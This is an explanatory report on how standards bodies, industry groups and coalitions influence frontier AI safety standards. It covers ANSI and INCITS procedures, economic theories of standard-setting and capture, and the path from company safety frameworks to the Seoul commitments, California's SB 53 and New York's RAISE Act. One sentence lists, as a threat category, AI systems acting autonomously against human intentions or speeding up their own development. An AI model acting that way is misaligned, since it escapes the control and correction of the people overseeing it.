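# How professional bodies and multi-stakeholder coalitions shape safety standards for frontier AI

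## What a safety standard is and who writes one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that people build on them. Governments and AI companies try to set safety rules for these models. Associations of engineers and scientists, groups of AI developers, and coalitions of companies, charities, universities and officials also try to shape the rules by publishing positions, bringing people together and sending comments to regulators. It is hard to establish whether this work changes the rules or what developers do, partly because "standard" and "influence" can each mean several things.

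"Frontier" has more than one meaning. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) uses it for highly capable foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That definition and the relative one above mostly cover the same models, but they can differ. A model that led the field in 2023 is no longer at the frontier in the relative sense, but it may still pose any danger it posed then.

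### One requirement in six forms

The usual formal definition of a standard comes from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. They define it as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The economist Julia Lane quotes this definition in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

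Much of what people call a safety standard in frontier AI would fail that definition because no recognised body has approved it. It is more useful to define a safety standard broadly, as a written, repeatable specification, voluntary or required, of how to assess, limit or report a system's risks. The most important requirement is repeatability, meaning that two competent teams following the same specification on the same model should do roughly the same thing.

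The idea that a developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities before release could take any of the forms in this table (the wordings are invented).

| Form | The requirement in that form | What happens to a developer that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "Developers should understand the dangers of a model before they release it." | Nothing definite, and people can disagree about whether it did |
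| Pledge | "We, the undersigned companies, will test our most capable models for dangerous capabilities before release." | Bad publicity |
| Company policy | "Our safety team runs our cyber and biology tests before launch. A model above our threshold waits for safeguards." | The company answers to itself, and can rewrite the policy |
| Benchmark | "Here are 300 questions on handling viruses. The score is the percentage correct." | Nothing, since a benchmark is a measuring tool and creates no duty to use it |
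| Safety standard | "Before release, the developer shall test for each capability in Annex A by the method in Annex B, and shall report the results as in Annex C." | It can no longer claim to conform, which matters more if a contract or a law refers to the standard |
| Law | "No developer may release a covered model without testing it for dangerous capabilities." | A fine or an order |

Frontier developers usually write their company policies as frontier AI frameworks, which are published rules linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies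 that published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

Text often moves between these forms. According to the same paper, new legislation increasingly builds the companies' frameworks into reporting requirements, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), counts three US states with statutes on these frameworks. Text also moves from official codes into model policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model company policy from a research organisation that tests AI systems, draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A requirement may therefore start in one company's policy, pass into an official code and then appear in another company's policy, which makes it hard to tell who influenced whom.

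A voluntary, privately written standard can gain force through a legal hook, a provision in law that attaches a consequence to following or ignoring the standard. The EU does this formally through harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

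Standards also differ in purpose. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* borrows a taxonomy of five classes: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. Pre-release testing needs at least two of these: a management standard to specify who must test and when, and a measurement or testing standard to specify how. In 2024 the paper found that standards organisations had concentrated on terminology and were starting to move towards management, and that there were few AI standards of the other kinds.

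### Who may join, who pays, who decides

A professional association, such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), has individual members who pay dues and typically elect their representatives. An industry body has companies as members, which fund and direct it, as AI developers do with the Frontier Model Forum. A multi-stakeholder coalition draws its members from at least two of industry, civil society, academia and government. The Partnership on AI is the best-known example in this field. Such coalitions often rely on companies and foundations for money, so their funders and members may differ.

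All of these can publish whatever their members or boards approve. An accredited standards developer has less freedom, because it has agreed to follow rules of openness, balance and consensus. INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that oversees the US standards system. A government body can also be an accredited developer. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) sets the rules one of the agency's laboratories follows when it develops standards.

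The members of an international standards organisation are usually countries. ISO and IEC run a joint AI committee, SC 42, which had 48 participating members according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). National delegations have equal votes on the committee, while a company has no vote of its own and has to work through a national delegation. ISO and IEC earn income from their standards, most of which are behind a paywall. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has 194 member states plus more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations.

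The categories overlap. The IEEE, for example, is a professional association of engineers that also has a standards arm. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* describes that arm's participants as disproportionately US-based. None of the bodies above is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a public regulator. The usual example is FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

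### From proposal to publication

ANSI's Essential Requirements set the minimum procedure for American standards (ANSI, 2025; unchanged in ANSI, 2026), and each accredited developer adds detail. INCITS is worth following closely because it now has a frontier AI project, INCITS 594202x. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants to the project in June. The steps and numbers specific to INCITS come from its procedures (INCITS, 2021), and some may have changed because a revision was open for comment until 2 January 2026.

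1. Somebody proposes a project. Any person or organisation may do this, member or not, and technical work may not start without an approved proposal. A proposal from inside a technical committee needs two-thirds of the yes and no votes, and also a majority of the committee's whole voting membership.
2. INCITS assigns the project to a committee, announces it, and asks for members and technical contributions. ANSI lists it for 30 days of comment. If a commenter claims that the standard would duplicate or conflict with an existing one, the affected groups must meet within 90 days of the deadline to discuss whether anyone needs it.
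3. The technical committee, or a working group under it, writes the draft. The formal rules are thinnest here, although this is probably where most of the wording comes from.
4. ANSI lists the draft for public comment. An interested party in a World Trade Organization member country can ask for a total of at least 60 days. Any later change of substance needs a fresh listing, and turning one "should" into "shall" counts as substance.
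5. The consensus body, the group whose vote decides, holds a ballot. ANSI's example of a sufficient result is that a majority of members vote and two-thirds of those voting yes or no approve. At INCITS the technical committee makes a recommendation and the Executive Board votes on the standard.
6. The developer must try to resolve every objection to the draft and write back to each objector with reasons. Unresolved objections return to the voters, who may change their votes. At INCITS this repeat ballot lasts 14 days.
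7. A party that the process has harmed may appeal. At INCITS it has 15 days to complain about a decision, and if talks fail a panel of three hears the case. The appellant picks one panellist, the INCITS secretariat picks another, and they agree on the third.
8. ANSI's Board of Standards Review examines the record and approves or refuses. The developer then has six months to publish, and must normally revise or reaffirm the standard within five years.

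INCITS hears only appeals about procedure. A biologist could win an appeal if the committee had ignored her comment, but not by arguing that the testing method would miss a dangerous model. ANSI's board can refuse a standard that is against the public interest, but it mostly checks whether the standard's developer gave notice, counted votes and answered objections. Although approval is good evidence that the process was fair, it is therefore only weak evidence that the tests work.

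In defined circumstances, a provisional standard can be issued more quickly. It needs two-thirds approval in a ballot that can be as short as two weeks, with no duty to resolve comments and no right of appeal before it is issued, and it expires within two years. The speed is attractive for a technology that changes by the month, but it comes from dropping safeguards that protect outsiders.

International standards go through similar stages but have different voters. ISO/IEC (1994) required approval from 75% of the national bodies casting a vote before a standard from the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, the parent of SC 42, could be published.

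### Openness, balance and consensus

Openness means that anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, that there are no undue financial barriers, and that voting does not depend on belonging to another organisation. In 2024, INCITS charged $2,275 for a seat on a technical committee. According to its price list for that year, a seat on its Executive Board cost $46,000 for a producer with revenue above $25 million and $11,100 for a smaller one. One committee fee covers a principal representative and any number of alternates, according to INCITS's *Membership Info*, so a large AI developer can send a team for the price a charity pays to send one person. Staff time is probably a bigger barrier than fees. Some standards developers pay for consumers to attend, but ANSI (2025) does not require this and instead runs a fund to help.

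Balance is a limit on how many seats any one interest may hold. ANSI's historical criterion for safety-related standards is that no interest category exceeds one-third of the consensus body, so producers could hold at most five seats on a body of 15. For other standards, the criterion is that no category holds a majority. Standards developers must at least consider having categories for producers, users and a general interest, and they normally classify people by employer or sponsor.

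The balance requirement is a weaker protection than it looks. A lopsided body has to do outreach, but ANSI requires a test for dominance only after a written complaint. A firm that builds products on a frontier developer's model might well count as a user while sharing most of that developer's commercial interests. The requirement therefore reduces but does not remove the risk of capture, in which a rule-making process is steered toward the interests of those it should govern. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces openness, balance and related requirements to antitrust law, trade law, public procurement and institutional norms. These origins may explain why the rules are better suited to stopping one company from shutting out another than to representing people whom an accident would harm.

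Consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition on an important point, but it need not be unanimous. ANSI defines it as "substantial agreement" by more than a simple majority, after an effort to resolve every objection. A determined minority can slow a standard under this rule but usually cannot stop it.

### What counts as influence

Bodies that cannot make law can shape safety standards in three ways. They can write position papers, such as ARI's August 2026 blueprint for federal rules on frontier AI. They can bring developers, officials and critics together in meetings or on committees, where they may agree on common terms. They can also engage directly with regulators by answering consultations, giving evidence and lending experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter about a planned standard for testing and evaluation,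 is an example of direct engagement.

In its "zero drafts" project, NIST collects views, writes a draft and submits it to a standards developer as a proposal. A comment that NIST accepts can therefore shape the text before the voting committee's first meeting. NIST released the first such draft, on documenting AI models and datasets, in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September (ANSI, 2026).

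A body's influence on a standard or on conduct is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that body. Lane defines the impact of a standard in the same way, as $Y_1 - Y_0$, where $Y_1$ is the outcome with the intervention and $Y_0$ is the outcome without it. Nobody observes $Y_0$, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a comparison group.

Suppose a body publishes guidance on pre-release testing, and the share of its members who publish test results rises from 30% to 70% in a year. If the share among similar non-members rose from 30% to 60% over the same year, the better estimate of the guidance's effect is 10 percentage points, rather than the full 40. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but Lane warns that firms that take part in standards work may differ systematically from those that don't. More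 careful companies may be more likely to join, for example. Frontier AI also has only about a dozen developers, who all read the same documents, so almost none of them can serve as a comparison group.

People who say a body has influence often mean one of four things. The body may have had a seat on the committee. An official document may cite it. It may have changed a text, so that a draft requiring tests "before public release" came to require them "before internal use" when it otherwise would not have. Or it may have changed conduct, so that a developer held back a model until the tests were finished. Each can happen without the others. A committee member can sit through two years of meetings and alter nothing, and a company can adopt a position paper that no official text mentions. Lane observes that people often treat developing a standard as an end in itself, and finds very little work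 on whether standards in general achieve their goals.

Different kinds of evidence can show different items on that list. Membership lists and head counts show presence. Comparing a position paper with successive drafts can show that the paper was cited and sometimes that the text changed, although a match may only mean that both documents drew on the same source. Interviews can explain why a clause moved, but the people interviewed have reasons to remember their own part as large. Case reports can show how a body got its way, but only in cases that someone thought worth reporting. Records of what companies did after signing a commitment show their conduct but seldom its cause. The best causal estimates come from older industries with many firms and long runs of data, and they apply to frontier AI only as far as those industries resemble it.

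## Theory: what should give a standards body influence

Political scientists and economists have developed five theories that help explain why some standards bodies matter more than others. The theories were built for product standards, factory conditions and pollution, so each makes assumptions that may not hold for frontier AI. A theory of national delegations and a model of committee bargaining explain who gets their wording into a standard. Club theory and a model of political pre-emption explain why a company would change its conduct. The governance triangle covers a rule from its first proposal to its enforcement.

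### The governance triangle

A railway gauge and a limit on factory emissions are both standards, but companies have different reasons to follow them. Every railway gains from using the same gauge as others, and the gain grows as more of them adopt it. An emission limit addresses what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each factory does better by polluting, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everybody stopped. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) uses the term "regulatory standard-setting" for voluntary rules that address such problems. Pre-release testing mostly poses this kind of problem, because a developer that skips the tests can launch sooner. A common format for reporting test results is more like the railway gauge.

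Abbott and Snidal, in *The Governance Triangle* (2009), argue that a scheme for regulatory standards needs four competences. Expertise is knowledge of the technology and of how rules work. Operational capacity is the staff, money and authority to put a rule into practice. Independence means autonomy from the companies under the rule, and representativeness means that the people it affects have a say in it. The scheme needs some mix of these at each of five stages: setting the agenda, negotiating the text, implementing it, monitoring compliance and enforcing it.

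No kind of actor is strong in all four. Firms know the technology and can change their own procedures, but they cannot oversee themselves independently, and they represent few of the people at risk. Civil groups can be independent and speak for some of those people, but they cannot make a company run a test. States represent their citizens and can compel companies, but only within their borders, and they may lack technical staff. A body of developers alone might therefore write a good test and get its members to run it, but struggle with monitoring because outsiders have little reason to believe its reports.

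The triangle is a map with states, firms and civil society groups at its corners. Abbott and Snidal place each scheme according to how much each group shares in running it. Responsible Care, which the chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster, sits in the firms' corner. The Forest Stewardship Council, a joint effort of companies and environmental groups, sits between the firms' corner and the civil society corner. Of the 51 schemes on their list, 27 have a single dominant group, and all three groups share control of only five. The list is a set of examples, and one entry can stand for many similar company codes.

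Few schemes bring in all three groups, even though mixed schemes may have the advantage. Abbott and Snidal explain this by bargaining. Partners who pool their competences must also share control, and they want different rules. A company that can act alone may prefer a weaker scheme that it runs itself.

Governments can fill some of the gaps by convening, supporting and steering private rule-makers instead of writing every rule themselves, an approach Abbott and Snidal call orchestration. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency began to offer public recognition, fewer inspections and faster permit reviews to firms that promised to do more than the law required and accepted outside audits. Abbott and Snidal think there is too little orchestration at the international level, and they predict that private standards would work better if governments did more of it.

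The theory is hard to test because it doesn't specify how much independence is enough, or how much expertise would make up for too little independence. After a scheme fails, anyone can attribute the failure to a missing competence. A fair test would require scoring a scheme's competences before its outcome is clear.

### National delegations

ISO and IEC account for 85% of international product standards, according to Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011). National bodies vote on those standards. Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence depends on how well its own standards institutions fit the international ones, rather than on the size of its economy. They call this fit institutional complementarity.

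Their argument assumes that one international body dominates its field, so the losing side cannot take its proposal elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) describes such a body as a focal point whose standard becomes the global rule. The argument also assumes that every standard has winners and losers. Companies whose products already match the standard pay little, while others must redesign theirs.

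Companies therefore have a reason to fight over the draft, which is easiest to change early. To change it, a company needs its national body to tell it about the proposal in time, and its country must then send the committee one position instead of several. Countries with a single coordinated national body, as in much of Europe, tend to do both. In the United States, many private standards developers compete with one another, so American firms should have less influence than the size of their economy suggests. Büthe and Mattli tested the theory with surveys of companies in several countries.

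For frontier AI, the theory implies that an association would gain more from getting a decent text to its national delegation to SC 42 before drafting starts than from publishing a better one a year later. The prediction is weaker outside ISO and IEC, because the EU's code of practice, the INCITS project and the companies' own frameworks cover overlapping ground, so a developer that loses in one forum can try another. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) summarises Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's model of such forum shopping, in which the owner of a technology picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. If developers behave this way, competition between forums should favour the most lenient text that outsiders still find convincing.

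### Consensus as a war of attrition

Farrell and Simcoe model what happens inside a committee. Two sponsors each bring a proposal, and each knows the quality of its own but not the other's. They cannot compromise, and neither can pay the other to concede, partly because payments between competitors could raise antitrust problems. Both would rather have either proposal than no standard. The contest ends when one of them concedes. Economists call this a war of attrition, since both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will concede first.

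If the winning proposal has quality $q$, its sponsor receives $Wq$ and the other side receives $Lq$. $W$ is larger than $L$ because the winner may hold patents on its design or have products ready to sell. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as

$$v = \frac{W - L}{L}$$

A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both sponsors follow the same strategy, the one with the worse proposal gives in first and the committee adopts the better proposal. A sponsor whose proposal has quality $q$ concedes at time

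$$t(q) = \frac{v}{r}\left[\log \mu - \log K(q)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the rate at which the sponsors discount the future, $\mu$ is the average quality of proposals, and $K(q)$ is the part of that average contributed by proposals at least as good as $q$. The wait is proportional to $v$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the worse proposal scores 0.5, and $r$ is 10% a year. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as losing ($v = 0.5$), agreement takes about 17 months, and the delay reduces the standard's value by 13%. If winning is worth three times as much ($v = 2$), agreement takes almost six years, and the delay reduces the value by 44%. The committee picks the same proposal either way. Waits this long do occur. Farrell and Simcoe cite an IEC annual report from 1991 that gives an average development time of 87 months.

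A neutral participant can improve on this without knowing anything about the proposals' quality. It lets the sponsors hold out for a while so that weak proposals drop out, then picks one of the rest at random. With the invented numbers, the best time to step in is after about 17 months when $v$ is 0.5 and about 10 months when $v$ is 2. The neutral participant could be a committee member with a deciding vote, a very large customer, or a government agency that will choose a standard itself if the industry hasn't agreed by a deadline. Farrell and Simcoe add that reducing vested interest, for example through rules on patent licensing, can shorten the wait without making the choice worse.

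They also admit that the result may be optimistic. The waiting game selects the sponsor most willing to wait, and a sponsor may be patient for reasons other than the quality of its proposal. Small firms are often more eager than large ones to have some standard, so large firms may outwait them even when their proposals are no better.

A more serious difficulty for safety rules is the assumption that both sides prefer either proposal to no standard. This is reasonable for plug shapes, but a developer facing a safety rule that would delay its releases may prefer no rule at all, and then it has no reason to concede. In that case, requiring consensus protects the status quo, and the committee most needs a deadline after which somebody else will write the rule.

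### Standards as clubs

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski use the economics of club goods to explain why a company would accept costs that the law does not impose. A club good is a benefit that members can share without using it up and that the club can deny to outsiders. In an environmental programme, that benefit is a reputation. Customers and neighbours cannot inspect every factory, but they can see whether a company belongs to a respected programme, and they may reward it for belonging.

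The theory therefore assumes that outsiders care about companies' conduct, cannot easily observe it, and treat membership as a sign of good conduct. A club has two collective-action problems. It must persuade companies to join, although non-members also benefit from the cleaner air, and it must stop members from enjoying the reputation without doing the work. Strict requirements make membership more valuable but deter some companies from joining. Outside audits, published results and penalties discourage shirking but add to the cost.

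A programme's total effect depends on how many companies join and how much each one changes. Ten members that each cut emissions by one tonne achieve less than three that each cut them by four. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension in all such programmes between attracting members and upholding standards. Bigger rewards may not resolve this tension, as they report that the government-run programmes with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. They trace this partly to the programmes' design, and an agency that offers more probably also sets stricter entry requirements.

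An AI standards body's influence depends heavily on whether anyone rewards developers for earning its certification. A bank that buys access to a model may care about reliability and price but have no view on whether the developer tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons. Most of the people who would be harmed if it did are not the developer's customers.

### Pre-empting the law

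A company may also volunteer because it hopes to avoid a law. In the model from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether organising politically is worth the effort. If they organise, companies and consumers lobby over a mandatory rule.

A simplified version shows the logic. Let $s$ be the protection that companies provide voluntarily, $\ell$ the protection that a law would provide, $b$ the value to consumers of each unit, and $F$ the cost of organising. Consumers gain nothing by organising if

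$$b(\ell - s) \leq F$$

so the cheapest way to keep them at home is to provide $s = \ell - F/b$. Voluntary protection stops short of what the law would have required, and the gap grows as political organisation becomes more expensive. If $F$ is high enough, companies can do nothing at all and still face no law. In this simplified version, consumers are no worse off at that level than they would have been after a political fight, because they save its cost.

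The model predicts that companies do more voluntarily when the threat of law grows. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure that threat, and found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals as membership rose. But Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that companies may also cut pollution to save money, so voluntary good conduct is not proof that a threat caused it.

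The model also requires consumers to know what companies are really doing. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned of voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the public judges companies by whether they have joined a programme because it cannot see what they do, an unenforced standard might hold off a law while providing very little protection.

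### One developer's decision to join

Suppose a developer can join one of three voluntary standards for pre-release testing, or none. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

The lax standard costs 1 to follow. Buyers know it requires little, so its badge brings in business worth only 3, and the developer gains 2 by joining.

The two strict standards require tests that cost 10, and fees and paperwork cost another 1. If buyers believe that members run the tests, the badge is worth 9. Under the unenforced standard, a member that runs them ends up with 9 − 11 = −2, while a member that skips them ends up with 9 − 1 = 8, so members skip them. Buyers eventually work this out, the badge's value falls to 2, and members gain 2 − 1 = 1 from joining.

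Under the enforced standard, auditors catch 80% of shirkers, and each one caught loses the badge and existing business worth 15. The expected payoff from shirking is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 15 − 1 = −11.2, so members run the tests and buyers can trust the badge. But an honest member still loses 2, so the developer joins the lax standard.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a law that would cost the developer 30. Joining the lax or the unenforced standard lowers that chance to 45%, and joining the enforced standard lowers it to 30%. In the table's third situation, the law has passed and gives a presumption of conformity to any developer who follows the enforced standard, which reduces the law's cost to that developer from 30 to 5.

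| Choice | No prospect of a law | Threat of a law | Law that recognises the enforced standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | −15 | −30 |
| Join the lax standard | 2 | −11.5 | −28 |
| Join the strict, unenforced standard | 1 | −12.5 | −29 |
| Join the strict, enforced standard | −2 | −11 | −7 |

The threat of a law makes the enforced standard the best choice, but only narrowly. It beats the lax standard only if it lowers the chance of a law by at least 13 percentage points more than the lax standard does, and one developer can rarely make that much difference. Suppose twelve developers could together cut the chance from 50% to 10% by joining the enforced standard, with each contributing equally to the reduction. Each developer would then gain about 1 from its own decision to join and lose 2. If all twelve joined, each would be better off by 10, yet none would have a reason to join alone.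 Developers might solve this problem by each promising to join if all the others do, especially if the chance of a law falls mainly when the whole industry has joined.

The recognised standard avoids the problem because the developer's reward no longer depends on its own effect on the legislature. Even if the badges stopped bringing in business, the developer would end up at −16 by joining the enforced standard, compared with −30 by staying out. Legal recognition should therefore give a steadier incentive than the threat of legislation, which weakens when politicians lose interest.

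### The capture argument and its reply

The companies that a standard governs can also influence it, so influence over a standard does not always benefit the public. The argument that these companies will capture the standard-setting process has five premises.

1. A safety rule imposes large costs on a few developers, while its benefits are spread over a great many people.
2. Taking part is expensive, so the parties with most at stake take part most. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium to large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards organisation, and they note that firms with vested interests tend to be over-represented.
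3. The drafters depend on developers for facts about the technology, and the developers choose which facts to bring.
4. Consensus rules let a determined participant delay a text, which helps whoever is content with things as they are.
5. People outside the committee seldom follow the drafting closely enough to object in time.

The text will therefore tend to favour developers where their interests differ from the public's. But developers and the public may both want to stop a careless rival from causing a disaster, and on such points the argument is no reason to distrust a developer's draft.

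The first premise does not fully hold for catastrophic risks, where each person may have a great deal to lose. A weaker form still holds, because one person's effort changes the outcome so little that most people will leave the work to others. The second premise is weaker where foundations pay for safety researchers to attend.

Mattli and Woods argue in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009) that small groups of powerful firms can capture regulation most easily at the global level, so international bodies may be especially vulnerable. This complicates the advice that a country should present a single position, since that position may be whatever its largest companies wanted.

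Defenders of industry-led standards reply that only the regulated firms have the necessary knowledge. A committee without developers might require a test that nobody can run, or miss a danger that shows up only in internal training records. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue in *The governor's dilemma* that anyone who governs through agents must choose between competence and control. Competent agents are hard to control because the governor needs what they contribute, while tight control stops agents from developing and using their abilities.

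Developers' knowledge of their own systems is a good reason to involve them in setting standards, but it does not show that they should hold the deciding votes, since a committee can take evidence from people who have no vote. Developers probably know best how to run a test on their systems, but that gives them no special authority on how much risk the public should accept, which is the question a committee settles when it sets a threshold. Outside testers, government institutes and former employees already know part of what developers know, and a law or contract that gives testers better access would further weaken the case for developer influence.

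### Six features that should matter

Six features of an organisation recur in these arguments, and most have drawbacks. Other things being equal, the theories predict the following effects.

| Feature | Predicted effect | Likely cost or complication |
|---|---|---|
| Membership and funding | A body with several kinds of members and funders should have more of the four competences and more credibility with outsiders. A body that developers fund and run should find it easier to get its own members to adopt its texts. | Mixed members want different things, so agreement takes longer. |
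| Decision rule | The closer the rule is to unanimity, the slower the work and the stronger the position of members who prefer no standard. A deadline or a neutral deciding vote should speed things up. | An early decision may pick the worse proposal. |
| Expertise and staff | A body that can produce a usable draft before the committee starts should get more of its wording into the text. | Experts on loan from a developer may bring their employer's interests with them. |
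| Independence | Outsiders should be readier to believe an independent body's reports on compliance, which makes its badge worth more. | Developers may tell it less. |
| Power to check and exclude members | Audits and expulsion should change what members do, where a bare promise would not. | Fewer companies will join unless the reward or the threat of law is large. |
| Legal hook | Companies should adopt a standard more widely when it reduces their legal burden, even if no customer cares about it. | More depends on the wording, so developers have more reason to hold out for their own version and to try to capture the process. |

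## Document tracing: from position paper to official text

If having a draft ready early helps a body get more of its wording into a standard, there should be evidence of this in its published papers. An investigator can look for it by comparing what the body asked for with what officials later wrote. The comparison takes four steps.

1. Collect the body's papers and submissions, with their dates, and split them into separate requests. It is best to do this before reading the later official text, because somebody who already knows what changed will tend to find requests that fit.
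2. Compare successive official drafts and mark every change. If a draft already met a request when the body made it, the request did not cause the match.
3. Look for the body's wording or structure among the changes. A rare phrase, or a list in the same odd order, is better evidence than a term that everybody uses.
4. Search for a common source, meaning an earlier text that both the body and the officials could have copied, and find out who else made the same request.

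A match that passes all four steps still doesn't prove influence, because the officials might have made the change anyway. Staff may have planned it before any comments came in. They may also have mentioned the plan at a workshop, which would give lobbyists a reason to request the change in writing and take credit for it. If ten commenters asked for the same change, the outcome might have been the same if any one of them had not commented.

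Document tracing also misses influence that leaves no text to match, such as a phone call or a company's objection that led officials to drop a clause before the first public draft. It therefore works best for bodies that argue in public, and it probably understates the influence of those with private access.

### The frontier AI framework, 2023 to 2026

A frontier AI framework is built from if-then rules, under which a developer applies safeguards if a model has a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum divides such a rule into two tests. An "enabling capability threshold" marks the point at which a model could help cause extreme harm if the developer released it without extra safeguards. A second threshold sets how good the safeguards must be for release or more training.

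Before the company frameworks appeared, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 recommended that development and deployment cease when catastrophic risks are present, until developers can manage them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes this recommendation. The company frameworks added tests and trigger points for deciding when to stop.

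Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, now called METR, published a primer on what such a policy should contain: limits on the capabilities a developer can safely handle, protections, evaluations, a planned response when a model reaches a limit, and accountability. Anthropic's policy credits ARC Evals with originating the broader framework that inspired its own, although the publication dates alone would suggest that the idea began at Anthropic. This acknowledgement is the best evidence of influence anywhere in the chain, since a company has little reason to credit someone else with its own idea. METR is a research organisation, so the idea seems to have started outside the associations and coalitions that usually write standards.

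OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework, released in December 2023, kept the if-then structure and graded several kinds of risk from low to critical. The British government had already taken up the idea before the AI summit at Bletchley Park, listing "responsible capability scaling" among its recommended practices.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. Besides the large American developers, the signatories included Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them, which in the extreme case meant not developing or deploying the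 model at all.

The Seoul text kept both the thresholds and the stop rule. It added the deadline, a promise to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders (including home governments "as appropriate"), and public reporting, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. But it was less precise than Anthropic's policy, which had named particular capabilities and fixed how much extra training computation the company could use before testing again. The Seoul text left the capabilities, tests and intervals to each signatory. Comparing the texts cannot show whether the companies then did what they promised.

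The Frontier Model Forum published its first brief, on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), in October 2023, according to its *Publications*. Its first brief on the components of safety frameworks appeared in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, and four technical reports on frameworks followed between April and August 2025. The Forum was therefore not the first to publish the idea of safety frameworks, although its members had written some of the first ones and may have discussed them at the Forum.

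The Frontier Model Forum's reports supplied a common vocabulary and recorded where members agreed. All six members had a framework by June 2025. According to the Forum, each framework covered at least two of three kinds of threat: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously against human intentions or speeding up their own development.

### From promise to statute

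California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required a "safety and security protocol" and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency. Advocacy groups including Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsored Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

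SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, responds to safety incidents and manages risks from using its models inside the company. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

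The statute kept the Seoul text's thresholds, safeguards and duty to publish. It added penalties and provisions on internal use and incidents. It dropped the stop rule. A developer must follow its own framework, but the law does not require that framework to include any condition under which the developer must hold back a model. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

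Some of the wording in SB 53 closely matches the Seoul text. Both refer to securing "unreleased model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. The same phrase appears in the voluntary commitments that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023, so both texts may have taken it from there, rather than California copying it from Seoul.

The closest match in wording between the Frontier Model Forum and the statute is the term "frontier AI framework", where the Seoul text uses "safety framework". This is also weak evidence, because Meta had already given its own policy that title. All four public comments that the Forum lists up to September 2025 went to federal bodies, so if it shaped either state's law, it did so through its reports, its members or private conversation.

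New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with language close to that of the vetoed SB 1047, including a ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law drops the ban and requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

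Hochul presented New York's law as building on California's, so the two clearly share a model. An association that wanted to shape New York's framework clause would have done best to shape California's a few months earlier.

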